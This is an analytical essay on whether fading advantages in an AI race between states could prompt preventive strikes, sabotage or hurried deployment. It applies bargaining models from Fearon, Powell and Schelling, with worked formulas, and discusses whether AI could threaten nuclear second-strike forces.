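# Perishable advantages and the pressure to strike early in races toward advanced AI

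## What is a perishable advantage, and why might it invite an early strike?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and its officials did not expect that to last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 plan for putting atomic energy under international control, conceded that the monopoly "could not be permanent" and estimated that the situation would change profoundly in five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about three and a half years later. Strategic writers call a temporary advantage like this a wasting asset, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg used the phrase in the title of "A Wasting Asset" (1988), an article on American strategy in the five years after the Soviet test.

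Several advantages in artificial intelligence are perishable. A government that knows of a secret flaw in its rival's software can exploit it only until the maker repairs it. A country with better chips or a better model can expect others to catch up. The holder of such an advantage may be tempted to use it before it is lost, by attack, sabotage or threats, or by rushing a new system into service. American planners felt that temptation after 1945. The military historian Gentile describes the idea of striking the Soviet Union first as widespread among them, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended an American ideal of never striking the first blow.

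### The basic terms

A perishable advantage is an edge over a rival that will shrink or vanish with time whether or not its holder uses it. A spy service that has copied the key to an embassy has this kind of advantage until the embassy changes its locks. A stock of artillery shells is different because it keeps fairly well until the army fires it.

A window of opportunity is the period in which a state can still act on an advantage it expects to lose. In 1914, German military leaders thought theirs was closing. The political scientist Jack Levy recounts in *Preventive War* that they were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a two-front war against Russia and France.

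Preventive action is the use of force, sabotage or coercion now to avoid a worse balance of power later. Israel acted preventively when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, because it feared the reactor might one day help Iraq build nuclear weapons. Preemptive action is striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. A state acts preemptively if it sees its neighbour loading bombers for a raid and destroys them on the runway.

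People often confuse preemption with preventive action, but the motives are quite different. A state that preempts does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, while a state that acts preventively wants to fight now because it expects a worse war later. It may still prefer that the other side appear to start the war; Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Richard Betts, reviewing Trachtenberg's later work in a discussion among historians and political scientists (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), calls preemption clearly the more justifiable of the two and faults the Bush administration for blurring them before it attacked Iraq in 2003.

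Levy reserves "preventive war" for military responses to a shift in military power. Covert action, arms build-ups and new alliances can serve the same aim, but he counts them as alternatives to war and complains that looser definitions cover too many things. "Preventive action" is a looser term, and it has to be, because much of what a state could do to a rival's AI programme would fall well short of war. Levy's complaint still has some force, because hacking a data centre and bombing one have very different consequences, and evidence that states do the first is poor evidence that they would do the second.

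### Why a fading edge might prompt action

The reasoning behind preventive action is "better now than later". A state that expects to decline also expects to bargain from a weaker position, face growing demands, and perhaps fight a war on worse terms. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), ties the strength of the motive to several expectations, including how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up and how likely a later war is. A deal may not remove the motive, because the rising side cannot easily bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

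But striking early is also dangerous, and Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Levy observes that if the victim can rebuild within a few years, the delay may be too short to justify the risk.

### Leaders and followers

Two quite different governments can believe that they must act before it is too late, and it is easy to treat them as one.

The leader expects rivals to catch up, so its lead is a perishable advantage. It may act to prolong that lead or use it to gain something while it lasts. The United States was in this position in the late 1940s.

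The follower expects to fall further behind, possibly for good. It also has a perishable advantage, though a less obvious one, because it can still stop the leader. For example, the leader's facilities may still be vulnerable, or the follower's nuclear weapons may still deter the leader. Levy writes that weaker states rarely adopt a preventive strategy against a stronger adversary whose lead is growing, and names Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an important exception.

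The leader expects the gap to narrow, while the follower expects it to widen. They cannot both be right on a single measure, but they may be using different ones. The leader sees foreign models catching up with its own, while the follower looks at the leader's new data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as one counts planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. So two governments could each conclude, at the same moment, that waiting favours the other.

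A lead that fades faster puts more pressure on the leader to act, but less on the follower. If rivals match every advance within a few months, a leader that means to exploit its lead must hurry, while the follower has little reason to risk a war over a lead that will be gone by next year. If leads last a decade, the leader can take its time and the follower has more to fear.

### The assets in question

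*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the atomic monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities, because the two would pass to other countries in different ways. Theory could travel by word of mouth or in a written note, though it might save a rival only a year or so, or nothing. Plants took years to build, and practical know-how came only from doing the work. Advantages in AI divide along roughly similar lines:

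- An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system, and it stops working when the maker repairs the flaw or the target changes its software. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker does not know about.)
- Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models, in practice large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and a lead in it fades as rivals buy or learn to make comparable chips and as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.
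- Research talent and methods are the people who know how to build the best models and the techniques they have worked out, and this edge fades when the people change employers, when they publish, or when someone elsewhere has the same idea.
- Unreleased weights are the numbers that make up a trained model which its developer has kept to itself, and the advantage ends when a rival copies them or trains a model as good.

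"Use it or lose it" applies literally only to the exploit, because the exploit is itself a means of attack. A country ahead in compute must first turn its lead into something else, such as a stronger model or army, and the lead keeps fading in the meantime.

A thief who stole an atomic bomb design still had to build the bomb, but one who steals an AI model's weights and has enough chips to run it can skip both the research and the training. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived for reasons like this. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect that in the long run better algorithms will let many actors build very advanced AI on widely available hardware. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A leader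 that permits such sales presumably does not urgently fear losing its advantage.

### When a temporary lead might become permanent

Losing one of these advantages would usually be no worse than unwelcome. The stakes are higher if someone can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. That part of the argument depends on some forecasts about how AI will develop.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of expert papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each supply their own definition, and the editors find that most of them combine human-level performance, general scope and some autonomy. Rendall and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring AI to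 do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The definition matters for early strikes. Levy holds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a strike when they carry the rival across an important military threshold, and the clearest threshold he knows is the nuclear one. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but no such event marks the arrival of AGI, so a government that had resolved to act before its rival reached AGI would have to decide for itself what counted as reaching it.

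Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The route from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems do AI research, because they would help build better systems, which would do the research faster, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

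A developer that got through the loop first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals indefinitely. This would be very hard to achieve against a nuclear power. The winner would need to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will provide neither capability. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. If Fearon is right, an AI lead remains an ordinary perishable advantage, however large it grows. Otherwise, a lead of a few months at the right moment could make the leader's superiority permanent.

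### Kinds of early action

The mildest measure is an export ban, which works slowly and openly: the leader refuses to sell its rival the chips or machines that would close the gap. A follower can instead steal weights or methods, which lets it catch up without damaging anything. The next step up is coercion, in which one side threatens sanctions or force unless its rival halts its work or accepts limits on it.

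Cyber sabotage goes further. The attacker might corrupt a model during training or shut down a data centre, and would probably use up an exploit in doing so, losing one perishable advantage to reduce another. Agents could also damage equipment by hand or assassinate researchers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that such attacks may stay covert. The victim would then not know whom to punish, so the threat of retaliation would deter much less. The attacker's identity would be clear in a missile strike on a data centre or a war over Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues regard its disputed status as a danger that an AI race would make worse.

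Hurried deployment is an alternative to everything on this list. A company or government puts a system to work before testing it properly, either to profit from a lead while it lasts or to keep a rival from getting ahead. This attacks nobody, but it puts the system's users and bystanders at risk. Miles Brundage, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that commercial developers already cut corners under competitive pressure, and that the consequences grow more serious as systems become more capable. Rendall and colleagues discuss the opposite view, held by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, that a lead gives a country time to be careful. In 2024 he urged the United States to race so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead on safety work. That plan works only if the lead is long enough to give some of it up and no rival attacks in the meantime.

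### What is in dispute

Informed people disagree about whether perishable advantages in AI give states a reason to act early that outweighs the downsides, and if so, which advantages do. They also disagree about nearly every step in reaching an answer.

Scholars disagree about the history of preventive war. Trachtenberg's own research persuaded him that the impulse toward it was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars had realised. Some of the reviewers among Jervis and colleagues think he takes this too far, and Betts holds that preventive war is almost always a bad idea. The impulse also does not always lead to an attack. Levy gives the examples of Britain, which let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and of the United States, which did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb.

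Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself quickly. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A disarming first strike may be technically unrealistic, but fear of one could still set off an attack.

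Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In her contribution to the volume, Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI, when states know little about one another's progress and may miscalculate, and concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks that speed is itself the problem, and that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

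There may not be a race of the kind these arguments assume. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They suspect that some American advocates of racing, including the technology industry, are exaggerating the threat. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American claim that a race exists becomes widely accepted.

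## Why might a fading lead make bargaining fail?

A state that expects to decline has a reason to fight now, but its rival has an equally good reason to offer it concessions. War destroys lives, money and equipment, so some deal should leave both sides better off than fighting. A fading lead is therefore not enough to explain a war without some account of why the two governments could not find that deal, or could not trust it.

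In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the puzzle with two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. It is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Changing the odds does not remove the room for a deal. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to it and $10 to the other, so both should prefer any split that gives the stronger side between $50 and $90. The room for a deal is always $40 wide, because that is the total cost of fighting.

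Fearon finds only two convincing reasons why rational governments would miss such a deal. One is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have a reason to bluff or keep quiet. In 1904, Japan could not show Russia how it expected to win without hurting its chances of winning. A government with a secret exploit is in a similar position, because demonstrating it might show the rival what to fix. The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets.

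Fearon also allows that some prizes might be impossible to divide, though he doubts this matters much. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that two states could always draw lots for such a prize, with the odds set to match their chances in a war. The difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### A promise nobody can enforce

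Suppose the weaker of two states will be much stronger next year. Today it would gladly promise generous terms forever to avoid an attack. But next year it will be able to demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The stronger state can foresee this, so it discounts the promise.

In Fearon's account, bargaining can fail even if neither state is mistaken or malicious. He assumes that the two states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims perfectly. The declining state fears, he writes, "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, and it need not expect a later attack. He thinks a Russian promise in 1914 to show restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

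The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give ground, its rival would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no need to fight today. But both sides know that next year it will prefer giving ground to fighting.

Powell finds the same mechanism in coups and civil wars. His general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. The rule also covers the fear of being struck first, since a state that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first. Powell emphasizes large, rapid shifts, but Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow ones can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

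### How fast is too fast?

The rising state can still make concessions now, while it is weak, but it can offer at most everything that is at stake today. If the balance of power is shifting too fast, even that won't dissuade the declining state from striking. A simple version of Fearon's model gives the speed at which this happens.

Two states divide a stake worth 1 a year. One is declining, meaning that its probability p of winning a war will fall if it waits. It could be either a leader or a follower. The winner of a war would keep the whole stake for ever, but war would cost the declining state c a year for ever, in the same units. The declining state's discount rate is r, so r = 0.05 means that it values a benefit a year from now about 5% less than the same benefit today.

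If it fights now, it can expect p − c a year for ever, which is worth

(p − c) / r

in today's terms. If it waits for a short time dt, the most its rival can give it in the meantime is the whole stake, worth dt. While it waits, p falls at a rate of v a year, to p − v·dt. Its rival then offers just enough to stop it from fighting on these worse odds. So waiting is worth at most

dt + (1 − r·dt) × (p − v·dt − c) / r.

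Now subtract the value of fighting from the value of waiting. After multiplying out and dropping the terms in dt², which are negligible when dt is short, what remains is

dt × (1 − p + c − v/r).

The declining state prefers war when this is negative, that is, when

v > r(1 − p + c).

The left side is the speed of decline. The bracket on the right is the most that a year of total generosity can add to what the state would expect from fighting. The discount rate appears because a year of generosity lasts only that year, while a point of bargaining power lost this year stays lost in every later year.

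Fearon's model uses discrete periods and a one-time war cost. His condition is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight both states put on the next period relative to the current one, and c_B is the declining state's cost of war. Shortening the periods and spreading the cost over all future years gives the formula above.

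### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r = 0.05, p = 0.7 and c = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.025, so the state prefers war if its chance of winning is falling by more than 2.5 percentage points a year.

Suppose its edge is fading and p is falling from 0.7 toward 0.5. If the edge halves every H years, p initially falls at a rate of 0.2 × ln 2 / H, or about 0.139/H a year.

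| Half-life of the edge | Initial fall in p, per year | Does the state prefer war at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.28 | Yes |
| 2 years | 0.069 | Yes |
| 5.5 years | 0.025 | Indifferent |
| 10 years | 0.014 | No |

If the lead has a half-life of six months, p initially falls at eleven times the threshold rate. After about a year and a half, most of the lead is gone and p is falling too slowly to justify a war. The rival eventually draws level but never overtakes, which fits Levy's observation that a shift in power can trigger military action even if the two sides don't completely change places.

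Patience makes war more likely in this model. At a discount rate of 2%, the crossover rises from 5.5 years to about 14, and at 10% it falls to less than 3. A patient state cares more about the later years in which it will have to accept worse terms, so a good deal now does less to make up for them.

Strength also makes war more likely. A follower with p = 0.4 and the same costs has a threshold of 0.04 rather than 0.025, because it expects less from fighting and its rival can therefore offer it a deal that beats war by a wider margin. *Unfair fights*, an article on preventive conflict and nascent nuclear programmes, similarly concludes, by a different route, that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely. So for the same speed of decline, a strong state that others are catching up with should be more tempted to strike than a weak one that is falling behind.

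Doubling the cost of war has little effect. With c = 0.4, the crossover only drops to about 4 years. This is because the rising state in Fearon's model makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The declining state bears c if it fights today, but if it waits, its rival will demand concessions that leave it no better off than if it had fought and borne c.

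Powell's version of the model reverses this assumption, so the declining state makes the offers and keeps what is saved by avoiding war. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the state is patient enough, it attacks when D(1 − d) > d, where D is the total fall in its chance of winning. In the example D is 0.2, so the state would attack only if war destroyed less than a sixth of the stake. But the declining state's own losses from war in the example are a fifth of the stake. Under Powell's assumption it would therefore stay at peace, even if it were about to lose its whole advantage at once.

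The result differs greatly depending on who gets to make the offers, and real negotiations presumably fall between the two cases. Given the other numbers, 5.5 years is best read as an upper limit on how slowly an edge could fade and still cause a war.

### When war costs more than it could win

If c is greater than p, the state's expected payoff from fighting is negative, so it would do better to give its rival the entire stake. No rate of decline can then justify a war. The formula no longer applies, because it assumes that the rival can keep pressing the state down to p − c, which is now below zero, and the rival cannot take more than the entire stake.

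The state may still prefer war if it thinks that losing the race would be worse than losing everything at stake. A government might expect a dominant rival to overthrow it, for example. Suppose that it rates this outcome at −L a year, where having no share of the stake counts as zero, and that losing a war would be just as bad. Waiting then leads eventually to −L, while fighting yields p − (1 − p)L − c, so war is preferable when p(1 + L) > c. If the state had an even chance of winning and war cost five times the stake, it would fight only if L were above 9, meaning that it considered the harm of domination more than nine times as great as the benefit of winning the whole stake.

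Fears of that size are not absurd. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Powell's argument to AI and use "trampling" to mean the United States using AI to threaten another country's survival. They think an adversary could decide that the risk of nuclear war is worth taking to prevent this. But they also note that the adversary might doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would want to use it this way. It might also expect American superiority to be temporary. Each of these doubts makes L smaller, even if the United States never finds a credible way to promise restraint. A state that fears for its survival also has a reason not to attack a nuclear power, since the retaliation could destroy it. If it counts that risk properly, c grows along with L.

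### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that war settles the matter permanently, which Powell calls "locking in" a share. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem, except by eliminating one of the states. If the loser recovers, the winner will soon face the same decline again. At a discount rate of 5%, holding the whole stake for two years is worth less than a tenth of holding it for ever, and ten years is worth about 40%. So an attack that only delays a rival's AI programme is worth much less than the victory in the model, unless the attacker can use the delay to gain a permanent advantage.

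A second assumption is that the two sides can bargain over the stake but not over the decline. Chadefaux (2011) considers this implausible in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, states also negotiate over the resources that decide who would win a war, and they never fight, however large or rapid the coming shift, because the rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promise believable. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was on its way to overtaking the Royal Navy, and the treaty eased the tension by limiting the fleets of five countries and scrapping ships, some half built. He suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because states often avoid alarming their rivals without signing anything.

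Chadefaux then looks for cases in which this would not work, and several of them sound like AI:

- States cannot hand over knowledge, training or experience as they can hand over ships. He does not think this is usually fatal, because knowledge mostly multiplies material strength, and a state can compensate by giving up more of the material. A country with better AI methods could accept a lower limit on chips, for instance. This gets harder if better methods make chips matter less.
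- Some capabilities come in lumps, so that any concession is either too small or too large. His example is a first nuclear weapon. A model's weights are also lumpy, since a rival that receives them has the whole model.
- The same asset may produce both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would cut its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and a government might be equally reluctant to close data centres that its economy depends on.
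- A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against all the others.
- Voters, armies or later leaders may reject the deal. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a follow-up naval agreement in 1930, which many on the right saw as treason, someone tried to assassinate him.

Secret methods are the worst candidate for a deal of this kind, and computing power seems the best, because governments can count chips, limit them, or sell them to the other side.

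Finally, the model assumes that the declining state can see the shift coming and can do nothing to discourage it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in military strength, not from a process like economic growth. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts the mild pace of German and Japanese growth with the jump that Iran would make by deciding to go nuclear. Debs and Monteiro show that if the rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack is enough to deter it, so there is no war. If the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists.

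The decision to train a much more powerful AI model looks more like the Iranian case than the German one, because a foreign government may be able to see that a data centre exists without knowing what is running inside it. This lends some support to Sarah Kreps's view that a more open race would be safer. It also means that the greatest danger might come from a nervous rival's mistaken belief that an AI programme exists.

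### Five tests for any advantage

The model and its weak points suggest five questions to ask about a particular advantage in AI.

1. How fast does it fade? The relevant speed is the one that leaders expect, which may differ from the one that analysts later measure. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that this has made the theory hard to test, because data on the power that states actually had do not reveal what their leaders thought was coming.

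2. Can its holder turn it into power over a rival? A lead in AI matters here only as far as it changes p. In the worked example the edge added 0.2 to the chance of winning. An edge that fades just as fast, with a half-life of six months, but adds only 0.02 would start to fall at 0.028 a year, barely above the threshold. One that adds 0.01 would not justify a war at all. A model can be far ahead on every benchmark and still fail this test.

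3. Does acting on it lock in a lasting gain? Stealing a rival's plans or shutting down its data centre for a month does not. Destroying something that takes ten years to replace might.

4. Can rivals see it? An advantage that both sides can observe is one they can bargain over, and the threat of attack may deter a rival from building it in the first place. With a hidden advantage, each side has to guess, and the holder may be unable to prove that it has the advantage without losing it.

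5. Can its holder renew it? A baker's bread is stale by the next morning, but this does not mean that the bakery is in decline. Likewise, a spy agency that finds new exploits as quickly as the old ones expire has no reason to hurry, however short the life of each one. What counts is the fall in p after replacements. The cost of replacement counts too. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state can keep its rival at bay indefinitely but finds that this costs more than fighting once and being done with it. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union for ever might "drive us to war".

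## When does the fear of being struck first cause a war?

A preventive war needs a shifting balance of power. But two states can also end up fighting when their strength is not changing and neither wants a war, because whoever strikes first would do much better than whoever strikes second. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this with a burglary in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like to let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to.

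Schelling had worked out the idea in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The two men lack crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. If both could put their guns down at the same moment, the danger would be over. A declining state has no such way out, because its rival keeps growing. Powell's rule about large, rapid shifts in power still covers both problems.

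### How large an advantage is too large?

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Repeated dealings might keep merchants to their promises, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who is killed cannot punish the other for breaking the truce.

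To see when a truce can hold, suppose that states A and B are dividing a stake worth 1. A wins a war with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. War costs them c_A and c_B. If A's share of the stake is x, A has no reason to strike as long as

x > p_f − c_A.

B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it strikes first, so it has no reason to strike as long as 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, or

x < p_s + c_B.

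A stable settlement has to satisfy both conditions, and none exists when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

If the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, there is no deal that both will keep. The table shows three cases, with costs of 0.15 for each side.

| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will allow A | Room for a deal |
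|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |

Even in the last case, some deals would leave both sides better off than a war. If both attacked at once and A had a 55% chance of winning, A could expect 0.40 and B 0.30, so both would do better with an even split. But A could get 0.60 by breaking the deal and striking first.

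The advantage of attacking first can eliminate the room for a deal only if it improves the attacker's chance of winning. If attacking only brings smaller losses than defending, Fearon finds that the room for a deal shrinks but never disappears. Technologies that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may even discourage war, because states that care most about survival will not want to gamble.

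Fearon doubts that the fear of being struck first often causes wars by itself, and thinks it more often makes other causes of war worse. In the middle row of the table, for instance, a deal is still possible, but the two states could easily miss it because of a bluff or a modest misjudgement. He points out that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of moving first, but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The fear became important only late in the crisis, and even then they had to weigh it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. The 1914 example is less reassuring for a technology that changes quickly, since two states might not have had years of peace under the new conditions.

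### Can fear feed on itself?

Schelling wanted to know whether small suspicions could build on one another until they caused a war that neither side had much reason to want. He assumed that each government had some chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mechanical error, and that both governments knew these chances. A calm government then has two possible mistakes to compare. It may strike a rival that would have held back, or hold back when the rival strikes. If P is the chance that the rival attacks, the government should strike when

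P / (1 − P) > (cost of striking by mistake) / (cost of failing to strike).

In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each government, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. A government loses 0.5 if it strikes when the other side would have waited, and the same amount if it waits when the other side strikes. It should therefore strike only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to attack.

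The suspicions do not build up. If P is below the threshold for both governments, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, and further guesses about what the other believes make no difference. If P is above the threshold for either government, both attack at once.

Schelling got his spiral by adding a warning system. Operators may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a given budget they can reduce one error only by making more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid tells its operators to act on weaker evidence, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Its rival then has reason to do the same. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can see what orders the other has given, and it might discover cheating only when war breaks out. Schelling suggests that the richer side might even want to buy its enemy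 a better warning system.

Powell has since argued that rational adversaries would not fall into such a spiral. But false alarms do happen. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recounts how a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. An officer with orders to act on weaker evidence might have reported an attack.

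### Weapons that can wait

Nuclear powers try to remove the advantage of striking first by building secure second-strike forces, which can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Schelling compares a standoff without such forces to a gunfight in the Old West, where the revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain anything by drawing first.

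Secure forces change both sides of Fearon's inequality. They lower the left side, because a first strike that can't disarm the enemy gains little, and they raise the right side, because the attacker can expect terrible losses. The left side can never be greater than 1, so there is always room for a deal if the combined costs exceed the whole stake.

One odd conclusion of this reasoning is that more missiles can be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. So when both sides have large arsenals, neither can gain much by cheating a little or needs to panic if it falls slightly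 behind.

Schelling also thought that Americans should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were impossible to find. A Soviet government that felt safe from surprise attack would have less reason to launch one. He wanted the US Navy to look hard for ways to detect submarines, because the Soviets would be looking too, but he hoped that neither side would find any.

Submarines remain a major obstacle to a disarming strike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has 13 missile submarines and enough warheads, 704 in all, to arm 11 of them. Each armed submarine would carry an average of 64 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

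### Could AI find and destroy them?

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of attacking these forces has been their main protection. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defence can never keep up. But much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from engineering, testing and paperwork. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do enough of this work to cut costs about tenfold. The leader's interceptors would then cost about as much as its rival's missiles. If the cost of interceptors fell further, to $100,000 in Pimpale's example, it would make sense for the leader to build more of them.

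Cheaper hardware would let the leader attempt several huge projects at once:

- Radar satellites could look for the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites could look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them.
- The same radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers on land.
- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down whatever survived the first strike.
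- AI could find software flaws in early-warning systems. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that attackers could take these systems over, but they might confuse or delay them.

Fearon's 2025 essay, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives several reasons to think that even superintelligence will not make a disarming strike possible. One is randomness. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can work out the choice before the order goes out, because it does not have the information. Crews of mobile launchers could presumably choose their hiding places the same way.

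Another reason is that nobody can test the operation. Air traffic managers can learn from failures because their system runs every day, but a disarming strike happens once, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together the first time. AI might produce better simulations of the attack, but its owners would struggle to tell whether the simulations were better or badly misleading.

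A rough calculation shows how hard this is. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 11 submarines, and these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 11 is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would have to be 99.9% sure of destroying each one. The chances may not be independent, since a sensor that can find one submarine may well find the others. A navy could test this in peacetime by following the submarines, but it could not rehearse destroying them all within minutes, together with the launchers, silos and bombers.

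The defender can also make the attacker's job harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and burying spare weapons. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, missile submarines could be put in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

Missile defence faces similar difficulties. Incoming missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can fly alongside them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Smugglers get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Fearon asks why a government could not smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

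Fearon thinks that disabling a rival's command systems would work only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. The defender could isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he is not sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

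A disarming strike depends on combining the readings of many sensors into one reliable picture. By Fearon's account, Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that this problem is too complex for any computer to solve with the information it would have. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book describes Geist's view that forces can keep avoiding detection by moving, exploiting ambiguity and using complicated surroundings. Geist also imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would use AI to confuse an enemy, so AI could also help the side that is hiding.

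Pimpale's argument about costs weakens part of this reply. A country that pays ten times as much as its rival cannot stay safe just by building more silos and launchers. But cheap satellites do not let anyone rehearse the attack, and a smuggled bomb may be cheap too. Some of the defender's options, such as hiding nuclear devices in a rival's harbours, would alarm the rival if it found them.

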